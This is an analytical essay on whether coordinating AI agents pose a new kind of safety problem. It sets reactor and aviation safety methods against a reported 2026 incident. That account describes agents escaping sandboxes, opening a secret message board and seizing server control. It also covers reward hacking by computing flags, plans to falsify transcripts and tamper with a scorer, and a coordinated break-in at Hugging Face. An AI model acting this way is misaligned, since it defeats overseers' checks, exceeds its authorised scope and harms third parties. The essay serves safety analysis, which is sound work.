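# Is unsanctioned coordination among AI systems a new kind of safety problem?

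## What is being claimed, and what would make a safety problem new in kind?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Some researchers take this as a sign of a hazard that reactors and aircraft never posed, because the parts of the system worked together against its safeguards. Others see a complex computer system that its owner configured badly, and think established safety methods cover it.

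This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "new", which can mean at least four things. Only one of these meanings would require safety engineers to work differently.

### Agents, scores and sandboxes

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a task without a human at each step. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes the loop as an ordinary program that prompts the model for a next action, carries it out, adds the result to its record and prompts the model again. An agent's intended scope is the set of actions, systems and contacts that its operator authorised for the task.

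An instance is one running copy of a model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that copying software costs almost nothing, so a developer can spread the expense of training over millions of instances. Instances of one model share the same weights, the numbers set during training, but each has its own task and its own record of past steps. A large group of agents may therefore all be copies of one model, and a behavioral flaw in one copy is probably present in the rest.

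The habits come from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reward. The model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high grades more likely, whether that was persistence or a shortcut. Nobody writes a goal into the model, so what an agent ends up pursuing depends on the grades, and only indirectly on what the designers intended.

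Developers use a grading program, called a scorer, in tests as well as in training. In ExploitGym, the test behind the July incident, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that serves as proof. A scorer that checks only the flag will also pass an agent that works out the flag without breaking in. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

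Developers run risky tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Few sandboxes are completely closed, because most tasks need something from outside, such as software packages. Developers make each opening with an assumption about how the program will use it.

### What "goal-directed" means

The safety dispute does not require deciding whether agents that "pursue" goals want anything, because "goal-directed" describes behaviour. A system is goal-directed towards an end to the extent that it tries other routes when one is blocked. A ball rolling downhill stops at a wall, but a group of agents "changes approach when a door turns out to be locked", as the cybersecurity trainer Rob T. Lee puts it in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*. An observer can test for goal-directedness by blocking routes and watching what the system does.

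None of this assumes that the agents are conscious or have a will, or that their written reasoning can be taken at face value. Newport objects that such reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its output, and that models trained on stories of rogue machines tend to reproduce them. That is a good reason to be careful about inferring mental states from transcripts, but a safeguard has to withstand what the agents do, whatever the explanation. A reader commenting on his post adds that describing agents in terms of goals is useful because it yields predictions. If the July agents had not expected the scorer to examine how they got their answers, they presumably would not have tried so hard to disguise their methods.

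### Three ways for agents to affect one another

People use "swarm" for several things, most commonly coordination that operators design. In popular coding tools, a main loop hands individual steps to secondary loops. Newport explains that this is largely to keep each prompt short enough for the model to handle well. Davenport (2026) mentions in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem. Davenport would outlaw large swarms, arguing that nobody can keep track of more than about ten agents. But in both cases, the operators decided that the agents should work together.

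Interactions between agents can also cause failures by accident. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The two models had the same objective, but when they shared a simulated road they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. A larger example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock-market collapse to which automated trading is thought to have contributed.

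Unsanctioned coordination towards a shared aim is a separate category, in which agents adjust their actions to one another, by messages or otherwise, in ways their operators did not authorise, and the adjustments serve a common end. "Shared aim", like "goal-directed", describes behaviour, meaning that when one agent gets stuck, another continues the effort. Observers can easily mistake this for designed coordination. Newport first explained the July agents as an ordinary swarm of main and secondary loops, but added a correction on 1 September because METR's account implied many hundreds of independent loops.

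Only the last kind, unsanctioned coordination, is at issue. When designed coordination goes wrong, engineers can find the error in the plan. They can stop a harmful accidental interaction with a barrier, because the systems aren't trying to get around it. A trading halt, for example, interrupts a feedback loop whether or not anyone understands the loop. With unsanctioned coordination, engineers have no plan to check, and the group may try to get around any barrier they add.

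Collusion is a narrower idea: coordination that works against the interests or instructions of the people the agents act for. Hammond and colleagues note that there is no universal definition, but that the word generally implies secrecy and a party who loses. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, a method for auditing groups of agents, make the loss measurable. Let $F$ score how well the whole group's choices serve the intended objective, and let $x^*$ be the choices the group makes in normal operation. A coalition $S$ colludes, to degree $\Delta > 0$, if it makes choices $x_S$ such that

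$$F(x^*) - F(x_S, x_{-S}) \ge \Delta,$$

where $x_{-S}$ stands for a fixed baseline of everyone else's choices. In words, the coalition's choices cost the intended objective at least $\Delta$. Plain incompetence could produce the same drop, so it helps that the audit also examines the agents' messages.

A minor detail of the July incident illustrates the difference. METR found that some agents used the message board to look for the intended solutions to their tasks. This was unsanctioned, since nobody had authorised them to talk to each other. Whether it was collusion depends on what $F$ measures. OpenAI lost nothing if it cared only about solved tasks, but the cooperation spoiled the measurement if OpenAI wanted to know what one agent can do alone.

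### The claim and the denial

In its strongest form, the claim is that coordinating agents break an assumption of safety engineering, which is that components such as pumps and valves may fail but will not look for a way past the containment wall. Agents blocked by one barrier try another route, and a group can divide up the search, share whatever works and split a task into steps that each look harmless alone. A single coordinated effort can then defeat safeguards that were supposed to fail independently. Checking the agents one at a time does not help much. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, a 2026 essay by Bariach and Harry Law, argues that a collection of aligned agents (agents that act as people intend) need not add up to an aligned collective. Hammond and colleagues had already written that such risks are distinct from those of single agents and of less advanced technologies, and that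 work on those other risks will not necessarily address them.

The strongest argument against calling this a new kind of problem accepts all of the behaviour but classifies what others call a conspiracy among agents as a failure of isolation. People wrote the loop, chose the model, set the tasks and left a shared service within reach of every sandbox. The model was reportedly tuned towards cooperation, so some cooperation was to be expected. On this view, an agent that gets round a barrier has exposed a flaw in the barrier, and engineers already know how to respond by isolating agents properly, restricting their tools, shortening their runs and supervising them. An essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, written before the incident, argues more generally that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so takes no technical breakthrough.

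### Four senses of "new"

Regulators of older technologies have already had to distinguish between different senses of "new". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a rule on changes to a power plant, reproduced in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The rule has separate criteria for a malfunction with larger consequences, an accident of a different type, a malfunction with a different result and a departure from the established method of evaluation. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) explains that inspectors use these criteria to judge whether a change needs approval in advance.

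A problem may be new in its cause, with a familiar harm arriving by an unfamiliar route, as when AI agents rather than people break into a company's servers. This justifies investigating, adding an entry to the list of hazards and closing that route, but it does not show that listing hazards has stopped working. The NRC (1999) records that in 1998 the commission's staff proposed requiring no prior approval for a change that created a malfunction of a different type, so long as the plant's safety analysis had already covered the result. The rule still includes a test for different types of accident, so a new cause can matter, but by itself it does little to settle whether a problem is new in kind.

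A new outcome is a harm that nobody has analysed before. This is a better reason to stop, and it counts as one under the nuclear rule. It can justify fresh analysis, emergency plans, or even a ban until the analysis is done. A terrible enough outcome might deserve more attention than anything else on the list. But severity determines how much care to take, and analysts may find that their existing tools handle the new case well.

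Agents can settle on a plan far sooner than human experts could assemble to make one, as Ayham Boucher of Cornell University told CBS News. Such differences in speed and scale usually call for faster or bigger safeguards. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, recalls the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, within a day. It led to the creation of a dedicated computer emergency team. Circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically, were introduced after the Flash Crash. Speed can do deeper damage if a safeguard assumes that a person will have time to step in, but the fault is then in that assumption, and an automatic cut-off may fix it.

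The remaining sense in which a problem can be new is that an assumption behind existing safety methods fails. Only this can make a problem different in kind. Safety methods use evidence such as test results, failure rates and inspections to infer that a system is safe enough. New causes, outcomes and speeds change the inputs to that inference. When an assumption fails, the inference itself is no longer sound, so engineers can gather the same evidence as carefully as ever and learn much less from it than they think.

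Aviation law comes close to this sense. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.B.75 Special conditions* requires extra specifications when a product has features that are novel relative to the design practices behind the existing ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's counterpart (FAA, 2014) is much the same. Novelty here means a mismatch with what the rule-writers assumed. But the British rule also requires conditions that restore an equivalent level of safety, which suggests that regulators expect to handle most novel features by adding requirements. A failed assumption that engineers can repair in this way calls only for an adjustment.

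### The test

A safety problem is new in kind when an assumption that existing safety methods need fails and adjusting those methods cannot restore it.

Suppose a lock's designers worry only about wear. They open and close samples a hundred thousand times, measure how often the mechanism fails, and estimate that a lock has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year. For a more important door, they fit two locks. If the locks wear out independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in a million.

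Now suppose a burglar tries to get in. The one-in-a-thousand figure is still correct for wear, but it doesn't measure how well the door resists a burglar. Failures are no longer random, because the burglar tries whatever is weakest. The second lock adds little if the pick that opened the first one also fits it, so the one-in-a-million figure has no basis. Harder steel and longer wear tests would not restore it. The designers need a different sort of evidence, such as how long a skilled person with good tools takes to get in.

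The same two-part test applies to AI agents. If agents in separate sandboxes can pass messages through a shared service, the assumption that they are isolated has failed, which meets the first part. If the operator closes that channel and the agents stay isolated from then on, the problem was a configuration error, however alarming its results. If the agents keep finding channels that nobody thought to close, so that closing every known channel gives no good reason to believe they are isolated, the problem also meets the second part.

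The lock example also shows that a problem is new in kind only relative to a particular set of methods. Burglars are routine for a locksmith but new to an engineer who has only studied wear. Coordinating agents could likewise defeat the assumptions of reactor and aircraft safety while posing a fairly ordinary problem to people who guard against fraud or intrusion. Claiming that the hazard is new to every existing method therefore requires more proof than claiming only that reactors and aircraft never posed it.

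## How are reactors and aircraft kept safe, and what do the methods assume?

Engineers who design reactors and aircraft work out what could go wrong, how bad it would be and how likely it is, then add equipment until the worst outcomes are rare enough. They can almost never measure how rare those outcomes are, so they calculate it from the failure rates of the parts and an argument about how the parts fit together. The result is only as accurate as their assumptions about the parts.

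### From hazards to a number

Hazard analysis usually starts with a function the aircraft must perform, such as slowing down after landing. The analyst asks what would happen if the aircraft couldn't do this, or did it at the wrong moment. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers on meeting US certification rules, sorts the possible outcomes into five classes of severity and sets a permitted probability for most classes. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload is allowed to happen at some point to every aircraft of the type. A catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is.

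The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns that a calculated rate of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

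Nobody can confirm such a figure by flying, since a billion flight hours is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure whether software is reliable enough for lives to depend on it. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for highly integrated systems, because nobody can determine all the states they might enter. It lets manufacturers rely instead on what it calls development assurance, which is largely evidence of how carefully they built the system. They must show that they wrote complete requirements, checked them and verified that the design meets them.

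### Fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the technique for the US nuclear regulator, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) updates it. The analyst writes the accident at the top and its possible immediate causes below. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present. The analyst then does the same for each cause until the tree reaches failures that somebody has data on.

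One of NASA's examples is a tank that bursts if its pump runs for too long. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it if the switch fails. For this backup to be useless, both the switch and the timer relay have to fail. NASA gives each a failure probability of one in 10,000, so the combination has a probability of

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}.$$

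But both devices act through a second relay, which carries power to the pump. If that relay sticks, the pump keeps running whatever the switch and timer do. Using NASA's figures, this relay accounts for 86% of the risk, a spontaneous failure of the tank for 14%, and all double failures combined for less than 0.1%. Students who try the exercise often go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch and miss the relay.

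The example shows why engineers like fault trees, which can expose a weak point that a list of parts would not show. Like most of these calculations, it depends on multiplying probabilities, which is valid here only if the switch and the relay fail independently.

NASA advises analysts to include an operator's failure to respond to an emergency in a tree. It says they generally leave out errors of commission, in which someone makes matters worse by doing something inappropriate, because it is too difficult to set limits on what that person might do or to estimate how likely each action is. The FAA similarly considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible at present.

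### Redundancy and common causes

Redundancy means having more than one independent way to do the same job. Suppose that three channels can each shut down a machine, and that each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together with a probability of

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9},$$

or once in a billion demands.

Now suppose that 5% of a channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a manufacturing flaw in the whole batch. This is common-cause failure. Engineers often call the shared fraction $\beta$, and with $p$ as the failure probability of one channel, the chance of losing all three is approximately

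$$[(1-\beta)p]^3 + \beta p.$$

The first term is still slightly less than one in a billion. The second is $0.05 \times 0.001$, or 5 in 100,000, which is about 50,000 times worse than the independent estimate. Three channels are therefore only 20 times safer than one, rather than the million times expected if they failed independently. A fourth channel would hardly help, because it shrinks only the first term. NASA does the same calculation with a shared fraction of 1% and finds the system 10,000 times more likely to fail than under the independent estimate.

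Engineers therefore put much of their effort into finding shared causes. NASA lists real examples, including check valves installed backwards and several valves that a maintenance crew left in the wrong position. For aircraft, the FAA describes three searches. Analysts check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They consider outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, that could hit several systems at once. They also look for design or maintenance mistakes that could affect every channel. Under the rules, if the manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the whole set counts as a single failure.

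### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Copies of a program share all its bugs, so running three copies protects against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the code. In 1978 engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. This gives the promised reliability only if the teams make different mistakes.

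*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of this. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted a version only after it passed 200 randomly generated cases. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of another program, which had already been tested on several million.

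The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases where eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

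The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two angles at which this happens. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so teaching at one of them was not the cause. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

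Knight and Leveson acknowledged the study's limits. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), most of the programmers had little professional experience, and everybody worked on the same problem. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the technique objected anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. A follow-up analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) indicated that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent these shared failures.

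Engineers cannot assume that software versions will fail independently merely because their programmers never met. Independence is also hard to prove, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming it at the very low failure rates that matter. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) points out that the question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap. If one model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect their mistakes to differ.

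### Defence in depth and safety cases

Nuclear engineers use several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. In a typical water-cooled reactor, the ceramic fuel holds most of the radioactive material, a metal tube encloses the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes, and a thick containment building surrounds everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency divides defence in depth into five levels, each there in case the one before it fails, which range from preventing faults, through controlling them, to emergency plans for people living nearby.

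But defence in depth assumes that its levels fail independently, and a single cause can disable several of them, just as it can disable three identical channels. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed disabled all but one of the plant's emergency diesel generators and flooded much of the switchgear they fed. The plant had plenty of backup equipment, but most of it was low enough for the same wave to reach.

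A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reactor's operator might claim that the reactor will always shut down when necessary, divide this into claims about sensors, control rods and power supplies, and support each with tests, calculations and inspection records. A reviewer can then challenge any step. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

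A safety case makes an argument easy to inspect, but someone still has to want to find its flaws, and people usually write safety cases for systems they already believe to be safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe.

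### Perrow and Three Mile Island

All these methods assume that analysts can foresee the important ways parts affect one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow denied this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), using the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as his main example.

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of one of the reactors at Three Mile Island stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left valves in their lines closed. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open. A control-room light went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours. The operators' instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. They had been trained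 never to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had come on automatically. About half of the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

The individual faults were ordinary, but Perrow argued that they combined in a way that nobody had planned for and that the operators could not understand at the time. He called this interactive complexity. The plant was also tightly coupled: one event quickly led to the next, leaving little time to think. In his scheme, a dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, so neither is likely to have this sort of accident. A system with both properties will eventually have one whatever its operators do, which is why Perrow called it a "normal accident". Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds more interactions. He thought that society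 should abandon nuclear power.

Three Mile Island may not support the theory as well as Perrow believed. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The warning did not reach the control room at Three Mile Island. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that the causes were management failures of a kind found in many simpler accidents. This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident. It is a weaker reply to the claim that people will keep missing combinations of failures in systems like this, since hindsight makes one warning stand out from many others.

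A Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts gave a different answer. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, which all looked complex and tightly coupled but had very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's flight deck, sailors train constantly and watch one another's work, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Crews report their own mistakes because the organisation rewards them for it. When the pace rises, the people who know most make the decisions, whatever their rank. La Porte and Paula Consolini described this research in their 1991 article *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*.

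But the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and those records may partly reflect luck. Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of accidents and false alarms involving US nuclear weapons. He found a number of close calls, which the military often played down instead of learning from them. This fitted Perrow's theory better. Good organisation evidently prevents many accidents, but its methods depend on people who notice problems, report them, and broadly want the same outcome as their colleagues.

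### Leveson's control loops

Nancy Leveson, Knight's collaborator on the 1986 experiment, and three colleagues argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that both camps confused reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. A system can therefore kill somebody even when every part meets its specification, if the specification was wrong for the situation.

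*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) sets out her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first state what must never happen, such as the aircraft pitching towards the ground without the pilot's consent. They then draw the control loops that are supposed to prevent it. In each loop a controller, which may be a person, a computer or an institution, issues commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the state of the process. Accidents often begin when that picture is wrong. At Three Mile Island the operators wrongly believed that a relief valve was closed, and their actions would have made sense if it had been.

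In STAMP's own form of hazard analysis, analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The controller might fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is dangerous, give it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Analysts then look for reasons the controller might do this, including bad feedback and a wrong process model. A command can be unsafe in these ways even if no component breaks. The same analysis applies to people above the operators, such as managers who set budgets and regulators who rely on reports.

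### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are a clear example of Leveson's point. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The software used one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

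On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later, more than 20 times in all, until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both times a sensor had failed, but the software worked as specified. Its process model wrongly showed the nose as dangerously high, and pushing the nose down was the right command for an aircraft in that state.

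Boeing's hazard analysis had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow a known procedure. The absolute ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic ones, so the "major" rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail's movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. The test pilots therefore never faced the airspeed and altitude warnings or the shaking control column that the real crews did.

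The methods stayed in use after this, with changes. Boeing altered MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once per event and to leave pilots enough control to override it. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in 2020. Following an instruction in that law, the FAA's 2024 guide emphasises that manufacturers must document failure modes and the time pilots need to respond. The false assumption was about how people behave under pressure. Better tests and a second sensor could fix this, so the case counts as an adjustment under the two-part test for a problem that is new in kind.

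### What the methods assume about components

Most of these methods rest on five assumptions about the parts of a system. Perrow and Leveson abandoned some of these assumptions long before language models could use tools, and the debate over AI agents is mainly about the others.

1. Components do not search for gaps in the barriers. The FAA leaves sabotage out of its definition of an external event and points manufacturers to separate standards for security. Perrow kept this assumption. Leveson kept it for equipment, though she and William Young later extended her hazard analysis to deliberate attackers in *Systems Thinking for Safety and Security* (2013).

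2. Analysts can list the channels through which components interact. A fault tree needs such a list, and so does a search for common causes. Perrow had given this up, since interactive complexity means that some of the channels come as a surprise. Leveson gave it up only in part. She expected surprising interactions, but her method still begins with a drawing of every control and feedback path that the analyst can identify.

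3. Failures are random, or somebody can enumerate them. Random failures have rates that engineers can measure, and a finite list of failures is something they can work through. Both writers had given this up. For Perrow the possible combinations were too many to foresee, and for Leveson an accident might involve no failure at all. She put a list of unsafe commands in its place.

4. Behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use. Both had weakened this without abandoning it. They accepted that tests miss circumstances nobody thought to include, as happened with the MCAS simulations. Neither supposed that a component might recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

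5. Components do not alter the evidence about themselves. Instruments can break or mislead, like the light at Three Mile Island, and both writers knew that people sometimes hide mistakes or falsify records. For equipment, however, both kept the assumption. The light misled the operators because of how its designers had wired it, and anyone who checked the wiring could have found out what it really measured.

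## What did the agents do in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

The agents in the July incident did several things that safety engineers assume components will not do. They looked for gaps in their barriers, opened channels that nobody had planned for, and tried to falsify the records of their actions. They also made many mistakes and put much of their effort into getting past a check that did not exist.

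The fullest account comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, 26 August 2026, and Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from its side in July. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on some details, including what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

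### The test and the agents

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the flaw specified for their task and stated that any other approach would fail.

Many of the tasks had no such solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. The benchmark includes such tasks because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

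About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The research model was similar in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do without them. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary tests of agents with the instructions and software it uses in its coding product. Their tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

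Each agent had its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes could access Artifactory, a store of software packages. OpenAI ran a copy of it internally so that agents could install packages without contacting the public internet. Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see traces of what others had fetched.

### Two months of warnings

The first message board appeared in May, during training. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not access the files it needed. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note asking for it. Others soon found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write files, so they did not have to hack anything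 to leave notes.

By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly using information from the board. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Heavy agent activity continued until late on 4 July, when it made the server unavailable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

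On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a new copy of Artifactory, which wiped the old messages. OpenAI also removed the shared login and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within about a day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance, so the repairs addressed the break-in and left agents able to communicate. The agents' quick return to messaging is therefore not strong evidence that operators cannot keep such agents apart.

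Wiping the server did not remove what the model had learned, either. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. After the incident, it reviewed old training runs and found that some models had also learned to use improvised channels when the tool was off, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

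Training had also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that offered no way to set it. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

### From a request for help to a shared project

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new runs. By 17:00 on 8 July (all times are UTC), a few were using an improvised board. About six hours later, an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the target program discarded the output the agent needed. It had also noticed that it could create folders in a part of Artifactory that other agents could see, so it created one whose name was a request for ideas.

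Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise that it had started the messaging, and reasoned that many agents had discovered it at the same time.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested that the flags followed a formula the agents could work out from public information, and another later confirmed it. Any agent could then produce its flag without breaking into anything. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check each agent's transcript, the record of its reasoning and actions. They expected the scorer to reject any flag that an agent had not obtained through the specified flaw.

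METR reports that OpenAI had not set up this check, so the calculated flag would have been enough to pass.

Much of what followed came from this mistake. Agents described themselves as "poisoned" if the calculated flag had appeared in their transcripts, because they thought the scorer would detect it. All the agents looked for ways to stage a convincing solution, and the poisoned ones also looked for ways to erase the earlier evidence. Their main projects were to replace the target programs with easier versions, falsify transcripts and tamper with the scorer. These projects accounted for most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face.

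### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts datasets from tests similar to ExploitGym, and the agents aimed to use records of other runs to learn how the scorer worked. On 9 July, they gained easier internet access by taking control of a sandbox that someone else had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. The next morning, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online and posted them to the board. METR mentions two credentials, while OpenAI mentions 14.

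Early on 11 July, the same agent made a Hugging Face server disclose private data. Another agent repeated this and posted instructions, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join in. At about 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They ran code on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories.

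By METR's count, the roughly 1,200 agents on the main board sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The 700 agents that joined the attack included over 90% of the 533 that had already been active on the board for at least four hours. Some of the 700 may have taken part only briefly.

The 90% figure covers only agents that had already joined an unauthorised project, so it doesn't show how agents in general behave. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents that OpenAI launched used the board. Most of the others may never have found it, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused to take part. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part if they had longer to work, and that the likelihood could also rise with task difficulty.

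At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and Hugging Face could not identify the culprit. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI staff stopped the ExploitGym runs because of an alert about activity on the company's own network. They then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face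 systems, companies say* notes.

Meanwhile, agents had broken further into OpenAI's systems. Some of them ran on a different internal model and regained administrator control of Artifactory using material that earlier agents had left there.

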